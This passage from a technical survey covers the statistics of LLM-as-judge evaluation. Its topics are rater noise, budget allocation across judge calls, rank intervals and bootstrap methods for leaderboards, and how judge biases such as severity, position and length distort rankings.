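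The replicas also have to be separate calls. Anand's first attempt went through a gateway that stored responses and reused them for repeated requests. In 99.8% of cases the replicas were identical, and the estimated rater noise was zero, which made the judge look perfectly consistent. Anand discovered the problem because the copies had the same response identifier.

### Spending more calls on the noisiest answers

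So far, every answer has received the same number of ratings. But rater noise varies widely between answers. Some of Yagubyan's comparisons produced the same verdict all 50 times, and further calls on such cases add nothing.

In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) propose a method that gives more calls to answers with noisier ratings. The judge first rates every answer a fixed number of times, and the method estimates each answer's noise variance, with a margin for uncertainty. It then gives the next call to the answer with the highest ratio of estimated variance to number of ratings, updates the estimates and repeats until the budget runs out. In the long run, the number of calls each answer gets is roughly proportional to its variance. With 100 calls for two answers whose variances are 0.1 and 0.9, the first would get about 10 calls and the second about 90, and both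 mean ratings would have a standard error of about 0.1.

Saha and colleagues tested the method in a simulation on 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. The simulation drew from stored ratings by two small judges, which had rated each answer 30 times on each of four criteria. They evaluated the method by the largest error in any answer's mean rating. For GPT-4.1 nano's ratings of helpfulness, this error was 0.291 with 100,000 evenly distributed calls and 0.265 with 50,000 adaptively distributed calls.

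Saha and colleagues conclude that their method needs about half as many calls as even allocation. With 50,000 calls, it matched or beat 100,000 evenly allocated ones in four of the eight combinations of judge and criterion and came fairly close in the others. These budgets were far larger than most benchmark developers could afford. Fifty thousand calls are 50 ratings per answer, and the first phase used about 20 of those, so with only five ratings per answer the method would never have started to adapt. When they shortened the first phase to about 11 ratings per answer, the advantage had almost disappeared by 50,000 calls.

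Minimizing the largest error is useful when each answer's rating matters by itself, for example when selecting training data. A benchmark score is an average, so its error depends on the sum of the noise variances. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, derive the best allocation for each goal. The largest error is minimized when the number of calls is proportional to the variance, as in Saha's method. The sum of squared errors, and therefore the noise in a benchmark average, is minimized when the number of calls is proportional to the standard deviation.

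Suppose a benchmark has 100 answers, and the standard deviation of rater noise is 0.2 for half of them and 1 for the other half. Dividing 600 calls evenly gives each answer six ratings. The allocation that minimizes the noise variance of the benchmark score gives two ratings to each less noisy answer and ten to each noisier one. This lowers the noise variance by 31%, from 0.00087 to 0.00060. But if the variance between answers is 1, it adds 0.01 to the variance of the score under either allocation, and the total standard error falls only from 0.104 to 0.103. Adaptive allocation can make a noticeable difference to a benchmark only if rater noise is a large part of its error.

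When answers have unequal numbers of ratings, the evaluator again has to average within each answer first. Using the same ratings to choose those numbers and to compute the score can also introduce bias. Lee and colleagues avoid this by using the first ratings only to estimate the noise and collecting new ones to estimate the scores.

Their method also covers several judges with different prices. For each answer, it picks the judge with the lowest product of price and noise variance and gives that judge all the remaining calls. This is the best choice if every judge's average rating equals the true score, as Lee and colleagues assume. Without that assumption, the rule could choose a cheap judge that consistently gives the same wrong rating, because such a judge has almost no noise. On MT-Bench, judges' average ratings differed far more than rater noise could explain, which contradicts the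 assumption. In the HelpSteer2 experiment, the error stopped falling before it reached zero, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the judges' averages may have differed from the consensus scores.

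## From the fitted model to uncertain ranks

Sorting the candidates by estimated ability gives a single ranking but discards the uncertainty in the estimates. To keep that uncertainty, the analyst ranks the candidates many times, once for each plausible set of abilities.

### Ranking the candidates within each draw

With the posterior draws from a Bayesian fit, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Sort the candidates by ability within one draw and record each candidate's rank.
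2. Repeat this for every draw.
3. For each candidate, find the range that covers the middle 95% of its recorded ranks. This is its rank interval.
4. For each pair, count the share of draws in which A's ability exceeds B's. This estimates the probability that A is better.
5. For each candidate, count the share of draws in which it ranks first.

| Draw | Ability of A | Ability of B | Ability of C | Order |
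|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.02 | −0.10 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.05 | B, A, C |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.08 | 0.04 | A, C, B |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.09 | −0.02 | A, B, C |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.12 | A, C, B |

In these five draws, A beats B four times and ranks first four times, so we estimate both probabilities as 0.8. B ranks first once, second twice and third twice. Five draws are far too few in practice. With 4,000 independent draws, the simulation error of a probability near 0.93 is about 0.004.

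The analyst has to compare abilities from the same draw, because this keeps the correlation between candidates' estimates. If two estimates tend to rise and fall together, for example because both depend on the same uncertain severity, the candidates' order is more certain than it would seem from their separate spreads. An analyst who has fitted the model by maximum likelihood instead can draw abilities from a normal distribution with the estimated means, variances and covariances, and then follow the same steps.

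Ability θ describes performance on items like those in the benchmark. To rank candidates on the benchmark's own items only, the analyst adds each candidate's average answer effect to its ability before sorting.

A candidate with few ratings has a wide posterior, so it can be more likely than its neighbours to rank first and also more likely to rank last. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a cautious alternative that sorts candidates by the lower end of each one's ability interval. This order favours candidates with more data as well as better ones, so anyone who publishes a leaderboard sorted this way should tell readers.

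### How certain is the leader?

In the running example, 100 items have a variance of 1 between answers and 0.5 from rater noise. Suppose candidate A's average rating is 0.25 higher than B's and their errors are independent. The variance of the gap is then 2(1 + 0.5/K)/100. If the prior treats all gaps as equally plausible, the posterior of the gap is a normal distribution centred on 0.25, and

P(A is better than B) = Φ(0.25 / standard error of the gap)

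Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Don't Pass@k* and call the result the ranking confidence. The last column of the table covers the case where A has nine rivals, all exactly 0.25 behind.

| Ratings per answer | Standard error of the gap | A is better than B | A is the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.173 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
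| 5 | 0.148 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| No limit | 0.141 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 5, treated as independent | 0.077 | 0.999 | 0.995 |

Propagating rater noise correctly changes the first probability only modestly, from 0.93 to at most 0.96. Treating the replicas as independent, the error described earlier, makes the chance that B is better look like less than one in a thousand when it is about one in twenty.

A's probability of being first is lower than its probability of beating any single rival, because it has to beat all nine at once. On data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by accuracy, *The Leaderboard Lottery* found that the reported winner was truly the best model only 0% to 58% of the time when the prompts were resampled. Sets built to contain the best model with 95% confidence held between 8 and 35 models.

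Assuming independent errors overstates the uncertainty in the difference between candidates when they answer the same items. With the correlation of 0.8 from the earlier paired example, the probability that A is better than B is 0.98 at K = 1 and 0.999 at K = 5. This time the 0.999 is justified, because subtracting the two scores on each item removes much of the variation. An analyst has to check what the calculation treated as independent to know whether such a figure is justified.

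The probability also depends on which items the ranking is meant to cover. If only these 100 items matter, rater noise is the only source of error, and even one rating per answer gives a probability of 0.994. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri and colleagues likewise estimate each model's success rate on a fixed set of questions from repeated answers, so their intervals and ranking confidence do not account for uncertainty from the choice of questions.

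### Resampling instead of a model

A hierarchical bootstrap gives similar probabilities without a latent model. The analyst draws 100 items with replacement from the benchmark's 100 and uses the same items for every candidate. For each drawn item, the analyst then draws from the replicas of each answer. The candidates are scored on these draws and ranked. After several thousand repetitions, the recorded ranks replace those from the posterior draws.

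The number of replicas in the inner draw determines which benchmark the result describes. Suppose the evaluator has stored five replicas per answer. Resampling only the items and averaging each answer's replicas gives a variance of 1 + 0.5/5 = 1.1 per answer, which is correct for a score based on five ratings. Drawing one of the five replicas at random adds the variance within the stored set, which averages 0.4. The total is then 1.5, which is correct for a benchmark with one rating per answer.

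The averages of the stored replicas already contain rater noise, so drawing five replicas with replacement adds an extra 0.4/5 = 0.08 and gives 1.18 instead of the correct 1.1. This makes the standard error about 4% too large. An analyst who reports the average of all the replicas can avoid this by resampling only the items and keeping each item's ratings together.

### Why ranks jump near ties

A candidate's rank is one plus the number of candidates with higher ability. If A leads B by 0.001, lowering A's ability by 0.002 swaps their ranks, while a candidate with a lead of 0.5 can lose most of it without changing rank. The usual formulas for carrying a standard error from one quantity to another assume that small changes in the input cause small changes in the output. That assumption fails for ranks when candidates are close in ability, so the analyst has to sort the candidates by ability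 in every draw.

Exact ties also make bootstrap rank intervals less reliable. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, simulated benchmarks with known true scores and found that the intervals contained the true rank 98% of the time without ties but 66% of the time with them.

The fall is partly due to how they define the true rank of tied candidates. If five candidates are equally good, each could hold any of five places, and an interval counts as correct only if it includes all five. But one of the candidates will have the highest observed score by chance, and the bootstrap resamples around that score. That candidate will seldom come last of the five in the resamples, so its interval may leave out the lowest place.

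Posterior ranks have a similar limitation. A continuous prior gives exact ties a probability of zero, so the model always treats one candidate as better, even when the data are too weak to determine which. A 95% rank interval then correctly summarizes the posterior, but if candidates are tied, 95% of such intervals won't necessarily cover every place they share.

### Intervals that hold for all ranks at once

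Many leaderboards publish an interval for each score and leave readers to judge ranks by whether the intervals overlap. This test is too strict for comparing a single pair of scores. In the example with K = 5, each score has a 95% interval of ±0.21, so the intervals overlap until the gap between scores exceeds 0.41. But a gap of 0.29 is enough for a two-sided 95% test of the difference. *Don't Pass@k* nevertheless recommends declaring a winner only when the intervals don't overlap.

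The intervals are less reliable for a whole leaderboard than for a single score. If ten independent intervals each have a 95% chance of containing the true score, all ten do so only about 60% of the time. Someone who looks for the largest gap is also choosing among 45 pairs, so the gap they find is often partly due to chance.

Rank intervals based on pairwise tests deal with both problems. For each candidate, Neuhof and Benjamini test whether each of the others is significantly better or worse. The best rank in the interval is one plus the number that are significantly better, and the worst is the total number of candidates minus the number that are significantly worse. If two of a candidate's nine competitors are significantly better and four are significantly worse, its interval runs from 3 to 6.

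Because each interval depends on many tests, Neuhof and Benjamini correct them with Holm's procedure. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with the permitted error rate divided by the number of tests, the next with the rate divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Correcting the tests for one candidate at a time gives a marginal interval, which is valid for a candidate chosen in advance. Correcting all 90 directional tests among ten candidates together gives simultaneous intervals, which remain valid even if someone chooses the candidate after seeing the ranking. In the simulation with ties, the marginal intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time.

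An analyst with posterior draws can also build simultaneous rank intervals. For each draw, the analyst measures how far each pairwise gap lies from its posterior mean, in units of that gap's posterior standard deviation, and records the largest distance. If c is the 95th percentile of these maximums, bands extending c standard deviations either side of the mean gaps contain all the gaps at once with 95% posterior probability. The analyst then finds each candidate's rank interval by counting how many of its bands lie entirely above or below zero. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also derives rank sets from intervals for the differences between candidates, in both marginal and simultaneous form.

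*Low Rank for Rank* (2026) uses such bands to classify each candidate as certainly in the top K, certainly outside it, or unresolved. The candidate with an interval from 3 to 6 is certainly in the top six and certainly not in the top two, but its membership in the top five is unresolved.

Neuhof and Benjamini applied marginal intervals to 45 models from Chatbot Arena. Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place, and OpenAI's o3, in second place, had an interval from 2 to 7. Of the 45 intervals, 23 were identical to the "rank spread" that Arena publishes, 21 were wider and one was narrower. For example, GPT-4.1 had a published spread of 10–19 and an interval of 9–20. The published spreads already showed most of the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of votes.

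#### The choice of unit

The choice of what to count as an independent observation can matter much more than the correction for multiple tests. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, with 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. They compared three analyses of the same scores:

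| Unit | Number of units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One question in one wording | 570,000 | Every model has a distinct rank |
| One wording, averaged over subjects | 100 | Almost the same as above |
| One subject, averaged over questions and wordings | 57 | Several intervals overlap, and three models could be fourth |

All three rows have the same mean scores. The analysis with 570,000 units treats 100 wordings of one question as 100 separate questions, just as an analysis without an answer effect treats replicas as new answers. The ranks stayed about as clear when Neuhof and Benjamini used only 57 wordings instead of 100, so the overlap in the last row comes from differences between subjects rather than the smaller number of units.

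They also tested whether gaps exceeded a margin of two percentage points, and requiring this margin made ranks overlap in all three analyses. With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically certain, and a margin keeps it from deciding a rank. In the running example at K = 5, A leads B with probability 0.95 and leads by more than 0.1 with probability 0.84.

A leaderboard that combines several tasks can also predict the rank a candidate would hold on a new task. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* constructs prediction intervals for this rank from the rank intervals on the existing tasks. More ratings make the rank on each existing task more certain, but they don't necessarily narrow the prediction interval, because a candidate's true rank may be third on one task and tenth on another.

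### Ten re-runs of four judges

*Pinned and Still Unstable* is the most direct test of how rater noise affects ranks. Ayyagari ran four judges at T = 0 on stored answers from ten candidates, ten times each, on Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The others were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, although Sonnet 4.6 did not complete AlpacaEval 2.

The flip rate in this study is the share of the 45 pairs of runs in which the judge gave different verdicts on the same comparison. Yagubyan's flip rate, mentioned earlier, was based on departures from the most common verdict. On MT-Bench, where the judge scores one answer at a time, a flip is a change in which of two candidates scored higher. The table gives the MT-Bench rate for first turns only, because the judges saw the second-turn answers without the first turn.

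| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% |

Gemini changed its verdict at least once on only 12.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons and 13.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons, and the flip rate on those was about 40%. The flip rate is 20% when one verdict in ten differs from the rest and 56% when the verdicts split five to five, so Gemini's unstable verdicts were often close to evenly split.

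A judge's flip rate evidently depends on the answers and the output format as well as on the judge, although Ayyagari describes the roughly 40-fold range on the two pairwise benchmarks as a property of the judges. In a pilot on 80 Arena-Hard prompts, Haiku flipped 2.9% of its verdicts, about 20 times its rate in the main test, while Gemini's rate was only slightly higher. The pilot compared two closely related Gemini models and took the verdict from free text, whereas the main test compared each candidate with an old version of GPT-4 and enforced a fixed output format.

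#### Effects on the ranking

Gemini's noise barely affected the ranking. Its top one, top three and top five contained the same candidates in all ten runs, and no candidate went from beating the reference model to losing to it. Only candidates ranked close together changed places. On AlpacaEval, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and their order reversed in four of the ten runs.

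The Sonnet judges were less stable. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in 51% to 62% of run pairs, depending on how one breaks ties, and Sonnet 4.6's top five differed in 53%. A low flip rate doesn't guarantee a stable top five. Haiku almost never changed a verdict, but its top five still differed in 36% to 56% of run pairs. The candidates in fifth and sixth place were so close that they tied exactly in three runs, and one changed verdict was enough to swap them.

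Changing the judge affected the rankings more than rerunning the same judge. On average, two Gemini runs on Arena-Hard ordered about one of the 45 pairs of candidates differently, while Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 ordered about eight differently. Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in every Gemini run, but only eight held in every run of every judge. The comparison between judges on Arena-Hard is less reliable than the comparison between reruns, because a length limit cut off about 13% of the candidates' answers and judges may differ in how they treat incomplete ones.

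#### Separating judge noise from the choice of prompts

Re-running the judge on fixed prompts can't show how the ranking would change with other prompts. Ayyagari therefore used a hierarchical bootstrap with 20,000 resamples, run in three modes, and counted two neighbours in the ranking as indistinguishable if the higher one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of resamples. The first mode averages the ten runs and resamples only the prompts. The second keeps the prompts fixed and draws one run for each prompt. The third resamples the prompts and draws one run for each, which imitates an ordinary leaderboard with a single rating per answer.

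The table shows how many of the nine neighbouring pairs were indistinguishable in each mode.

| Benchmark | Judge | Prompts only | Runs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 4 |
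| AlpacaEval 2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Judge noise alone leaves up to four pairs of neighbours unresolved, but adding it to the variation from the choice of prompts leaves at most one more unresolved, because the choice of prompts already leaves those four unresolved. In the running example, with ten stored replicas and independent errors, a gap has to exceed 0.16 to be resolved when only the runs vary, 0.24 when only the prompts vary and 0.28 when both do. Adding judge noise to prompt variation therefore changes the verdict only for gaps between 0.24 and 0.28, and few pairs of neighbours fall in that narrow range.

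The number of indistinguishable pairs also depends on the candidates. Ten models of similar quality would produce more such pairs than ten models of very different quality.

All four judges ran at T = 0. Judge noise contributed little there, but it may contribute more at T = 1, where replicas vary much more. Ayyagari also didn't disable the cloud provider's caching, which may have returned some stored verdicts and made the judges look more stable than they were. Gemini had the smallest available reasoning budget, which could have made it more or less stable.

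### Rankings from a single run

Other studies of rank stability repeat the candidates' answers instead of the ratings, but the same arithmetic applies. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) had eight models answer 105 mathematics problems three times at T = 0.7, in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Ten of the 12 resulting single-run rankings reversed at least one pair of models compared with the ranking from all three runs.

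Each ranking contains 28 pairs, and even a single swap between nearly equal models counts as a reversal. None of the statistically significant differences from the leading model changed between one run and three. Going from one run to three lowered the standard error by only about 5%, from 0.0288 to 0.0273, because most of the uncertainty came from differences between problems.

Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues recommend at least two runs because two runs removed about 83% of the reversals. But they measured this against a three-run ranking that includes those two runs, so the agreement looks better than it would against fresh data. A second run makes the ranking on the same problems more repeatable, but it adds little evidence about which model is better at mathematics.

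*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* uses a firmer reference, the order of the models after 80 runs. Twenty models answered 30 questions from each of four mathematics competitions 80 times. With one answer per question, the rankings closest to the 80-run order had a Kendall correlation with it of 0.78 to 0.86, depending on the competition. A correlation of 0.8 means that about 19 of the 190 pairs of models are in the wrong order. Hariri and colleagues compared 72 ranking methods, and most produced nearly the same order when given all 80 runs. For data this complete, the amount of data mattered more than the choice among reasonable methods.

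The settings of the evaluation software can also change the winner. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) ranked 12 models under 26 configurations, and four models came first in at least one. Two of them won one configuration each, by three items or fewer. But Gemma 4 31B won 16 configurations by a median of 181.5 out of 3,679 items, and Qwen3 14B won eight by a median of 98.5. Resampling items within one configuration that either of these two models won would have made its win look certain.

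### What a leaderboard should publish

A leaderboard should print a rank interval next to each rank and state which sources of variation the interval covers. An interval that covers only repeated ratings describes the order for these items and this judge, but most readers will assume it applies more broadly. Readers choosing between two particular models can use a table of pairwise probabilities, while those who want the best model can use each model's probability of being first or a set of plausible winners. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) likewise concludes that a claim of superiority needs a stated target and decision rule, because close ranks on public leaderboards often don't justify naming a winner.

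When the data can't resolve the order of two adjacent candidates, they should share a rank or be visibly marked as uncertain in order. Ayyagari recommends deciding this from the difference between the two candidates' scores on the same prompts. Comparing each candidate's win rate with 50% doesn't work, because it only tests whether each candidate beats the reference model. Candidates that win 80% and 78% of their comparisons with that model can both be clearly better than it even when the data can't show which of the two is better.

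Ayyagari also asks for at least five judge runs per published entry. His own decomposition is a reason not to do this on the whole benchmark at T = 0, since even a perfectly repeatable judge would have left nearly as many pairs unresolved. Repeating only a random subset, as in the pilot described earlier, leaves money for more prompts or for a second judge, which he also recommends.

Publishing every rating takes little effort and lets others compute intervals for a different purpose, such as a comparison on a subset of the items. The file should identify the item, answer, judge, wording, temperature and run for each rating. Readers who have only the averages can't check whether the published intervals treated repeated ratings as independent.

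An evaluator who keeps adding ratings to a leaderboard until two candidates differ significantly will find false differences more often than the nominal 5% of the time. The evaluator can avoid this by fixing the number of ratings beforehand or by using a method that stays valid under repeated checking, such as the one in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026).

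## Errors that repetition cannot reveal

Rank intervals show how a ranking could change with new items or new ratings, but they leave out any error that is the same in every rating. For example, a judge that overrates long answers does so in every replica, so the spread among its replicas does not reflect that preference.

### Why averaging leaves a bias in place

Suppose a candidate deserves an average rating of μ, but the judge overrates its answers by β on average. Rating k of the answer to item i is then

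y_ik = μ + β + u_i + e_ik

Here u_i is again the answer's own deviation and e_ik is rater noise. The average over K replicas and n items is μ + β plus an error with variance s_u²/n + s_e²/(nK). Only the rater-noise term contains K, so extra replicas narrow the interval around μ + β instead of μ.

The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval would contain the correct score if the running example of 100 items, with s_u² = 1 and s_e² = 0.5, also had a bias of 0.2. It gives this coverage for a claim about items in general and for a claim about these 100 items only.

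| K | Standard error, items in general | Actual coverage | Standard error, these items | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.122 | 63% | 0.071 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.112 | 57% | 0.050 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.105 | 52% | 0.032 | Under 0.1% |
| No limit | 0.100 | 48% | 0 | 0% |

More replicas reduce noise and narrow the interval, so it is less likely to reach the correct score.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports how strongly a judge's errors correlate across repeated verdicts on the same item at T = 0.7. On LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 judge picked the better answer 46.3% of the time with one verdict, 47.5% with a majority of three and 48.2% with a majority of five. Each figure is uncertain by about five points,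 so the gain could easily be chance.

### Which biases move ranks

A bias that is the same for all candidates does not change the ranking, and neither does a constant severity. Bias affects the ranking of A and B only through the difference β_A − β_B.

Suppose A's answers to the 100 items deserve ratings 0.25 higher than B's on average, but the judge prefers B's style, which raises B's ratings by 0.35 relative to A's. The expected gap, A minus B, is then −0.10. With one rating per answer, rating noise gives the gap a standard error of 0.10, and A still comes out ahead 16% of the time. With five ratings per answer, A comes out ahead only 1% of the time, so repetition makes the wrong order more likely.

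Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind and another put it 11.5 points behind, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma 3 had written them.

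### A pre-registered audit of essay marking

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of essay marking mentioned earlier, measures noise and bias on the same essays. Its 12 judges marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection. The judges marked each essay three times at T = 0.7, although one judge became unavailable before the English essays were marked. Including additional checks, the study took 110,571 calls and cost about $460. Its hypotheses and decision rules were pre-registered before data collection, but the only evidence for that date is the project's own version-control record.

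The replicas agreed well. The audit measures this agreement with a dependability coefficient, a version of the generalizability coefficient that counts only rater noise as error. Nine judges reached 0.80 with one rating per essay, and the other three needed two. The coefficient does not account for severity, so a judge that scores every essay 200 points too low can get as high a coefficient as a perfect judge.

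Sampling at T = 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance among replicas, depending on the judge, as estimated by comparison with ratings at T = 0. Temperature changed severity by at most 9 points on ENEM's 1,000-point scale. These variance figures apply to judges that write only scores, because a limit of 100 tokens left no room for an explanation first.

The judges differed in severity by up to 219 points on ENEM, where Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the humans and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them. Their correlations with the human scores were still similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a correlation ignores a constant offset. On the English essays, two trained humans differed in severity by about 1% of the scale, while the range across the judges was 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but the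 standard deviation of severity was still 8 to 15 times as large among the judges.

Averaging replicas did not bring the judges to human accuracy. Two trained people had marked each English essay, so the audit compared the judges' errors with the typical difference between two human marks. Even the best judge had a smaller error than this on only one of the four essay sets (2.63 points against 2.74). On another set, its error was nearly twice the human figure (3.54 against 1.88).

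More replicas would barely have reduced Sonnet 4.6's error on ENEM. The average of its three marks missed the human score by 243 points (root mean square), a squared error of about 59,000. If its noise variance matched the judges' average of 1,877, noise would account for only 1,877/3, or about 626, of that. Unlimited replicas would lower the error to about 242 points, whereas removing the judge's severity of 189 points would lower it to about 153.

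#### The null result on leaderboards

The audit also tested whether severity distorts a leaderboard that ranks judges by their agreement with humans, and found no convincing evidence that it does. Agreement was measured by quadratically weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The audit estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays and subtracted it from the judge's scores on the other half. This reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges, the largest by 0.029. In a permutation test, random corrections produced reversals no larger than 0.107 in 95% of cases, so none of the 16 was larger than chance could explain.

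The test could detect only reversals larger than about 0.11, so smaller ones may be real. Its result also doesn't apply directly to candidate models, because the leaderboard ranked judges.

Severity can affect a ranking if the judge changes between ratings. All five changes of judge version in the audit shifted severity, by up to 133 points. If a leaderboard rates new candidates with an updated judge but keeps the old ratings for earlier ones, the shift affects only some candidates and can change their order. Re-rating the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably.

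### Position, length and family on MT-Bench

Some biases depend on which candidate wrote the answer or where the answer appears. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* estimates three of them on MT-Bench from GPT-4's scores and pairwise verdicts. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model for an answer's position, its length, and whether the candidate comes from the same company as the judge. The last column below gives each estimate as the probability that the answer beats one of equal quality.

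| Term | Estimate | Printed 95% interval | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown first | −0.165 | −0.253 to +0.076 | 46% |
| One standard deviation longer | +0.163 | +0.058 to +0.268 | 54% |
| Same family as the judge | +0.411 | None | 60% |

The printed interval for position needs checking because it is not centred on the estimate and it includes zero, which contradicts the paper's claim that the bias is established. The upper end may be missing a minus sign, since −0.076 would centre the interval.

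The corrected ranking and an ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.80, so they ordered about one pair of models in ten differently. Part of the difference arose because the order of the answers was unbalanced. Claude-v1, for example, appeared second far more often than first, so it benefited from the preference for the second answer. Showing each pair of answers in both orders would have prevented this, but repeating the verdicts in the same order would not.

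The value of 0.80 measures how much the correction changes the ranking, but not whether the new ranking is better. The same-family term is the least well supported of the three. If GPT-4 is the only judge, a bonus for OpenAI's models and a real advantage of those models produce the same verdicts, and only other judges or human ratings can separate them. A figure caption also states that the correction raises models affiliated with the judge's provider, although removing a bonus should lower them. The paper acknowledges that its corrected abilities still need systematic validation.

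### A judge that never changes its rating

Zhu argues that repeated scoring measures only decoding noise, because the instructions stay the same throughout. In a pilot, a judge scored 20 answers twice and gave each answer the same score both times. The reliability coefficient was 1.000, as it would be for any judge that repeats itself exactly, however inaccurate its scores. The result also doesn't show whether rewording the instructions would change the scores.

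The audit of essay marking shows that the wording of the instructions can change the order of the judges by severity. Rewording the English instructions gave a Kendall's tau of only 0.56 between the two orders. The order barely changed when the Portuguese instructions were reworded, with a tau of 0.89.

Zhu proposes that a judge should score 210 answers under each of three wordings, and has tested this design in simulation but not on a real judge. For a simulated judge with no rater noise, the estimated variance between wordings averaged 0.177, close to the true value of 0.175. But estimates from individual studies had a standard deviation of 0.183, larger than the variance itself, so three wordings are too few for a precise estimate.

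A study of rankings would also need several candidates in the design, to estimate how the effect of wording differs between them.

### When ratings alone determine the order

Sometimes a biased judge's ratings are enough to recover the correct ranking. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) work out when this is possible without correct labels. They assume unlimited data, so their analysis leaves out noise.

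#### Two rating levels

Suppose a judge accepts or rejects each answer. It accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. If a candidate answers a share π of the items correctly, the judge accepts

b + π(a − b)

of its answers. If a and b are the same for every candidate and a is larger than b, this share rises with π. The ranking by acceptance rate is then correct, even if nobody knows a or b.

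For example, suppose the judge accepts 80% of right answers (a = 0.8) and 30% of wrong ones (b = 0.3). A candidate that is right 70% of the time has an acceptance rate of 65%, and one that is right 60% of the time has a rate of 60%. The gap is halved, but the order stays the same. But if the weaker candidate's wrong answers are more persuasive and the judge accepts half of them, that candidate's acceptance rate rises to 68% and it ranks first.

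The result also allows for judges that treat their own answers differently. In that case it requires at least two judges and four candidates, and the ranking has to rely on ratings that judges give to other models.

#### Three or more levels

With three levels, the ratings may not determine the candidates' order even if the judge treats all candidates alike. Suppose a judge always rates answers that deserve a 1 or a 3 correctly, but rates answers that deserve a 2 correctly only 80% of the time. Its mistakes could all be 1s (a strict judge) or all be 3s (a lenient judge). The table shows what each possibility would imply about two candidates.

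| Candidate | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | True mean if strict | True mean if lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 2.10 | 1.90 |
| B | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.15 | 1.85 |

B is better if the judge is strict, and A is better if it is lenient. The ratings would be exactly the same in either case, so no number of items or replicas could show which is better.

The simplex in the paper's title is the set of all possible rating shares. With two rating levels it is a line, and the order of the candidates along it gives their ranking. With three levels it is a triangle, and the candidates lie inside a smaller triangle whose corners are the judge's rating shares for answers that deserve a 1, a 2 and a 3. The positions of these corners are unknown, and moving them can reverse the order of two candidates that lie close together, though candidates that are far apart usually keep their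 order.

Collapsing a five-point scale into pass and fail doesn't solve the problem, because it ranks candidates by how often they pass instead of by their average quality.

#### Priors on judge quality

Vossler and colleagues handle the unknown corners with a Bayesian model that places priors on how well the judge distinguishes levels of quality and on how much its behaviour may vary between candidates. Each posterior draw contains a different version of the judge, so the same ratings can imply different rankings in different draws. This widens the rank intervals, and extra ratings can't remove all of the added width.

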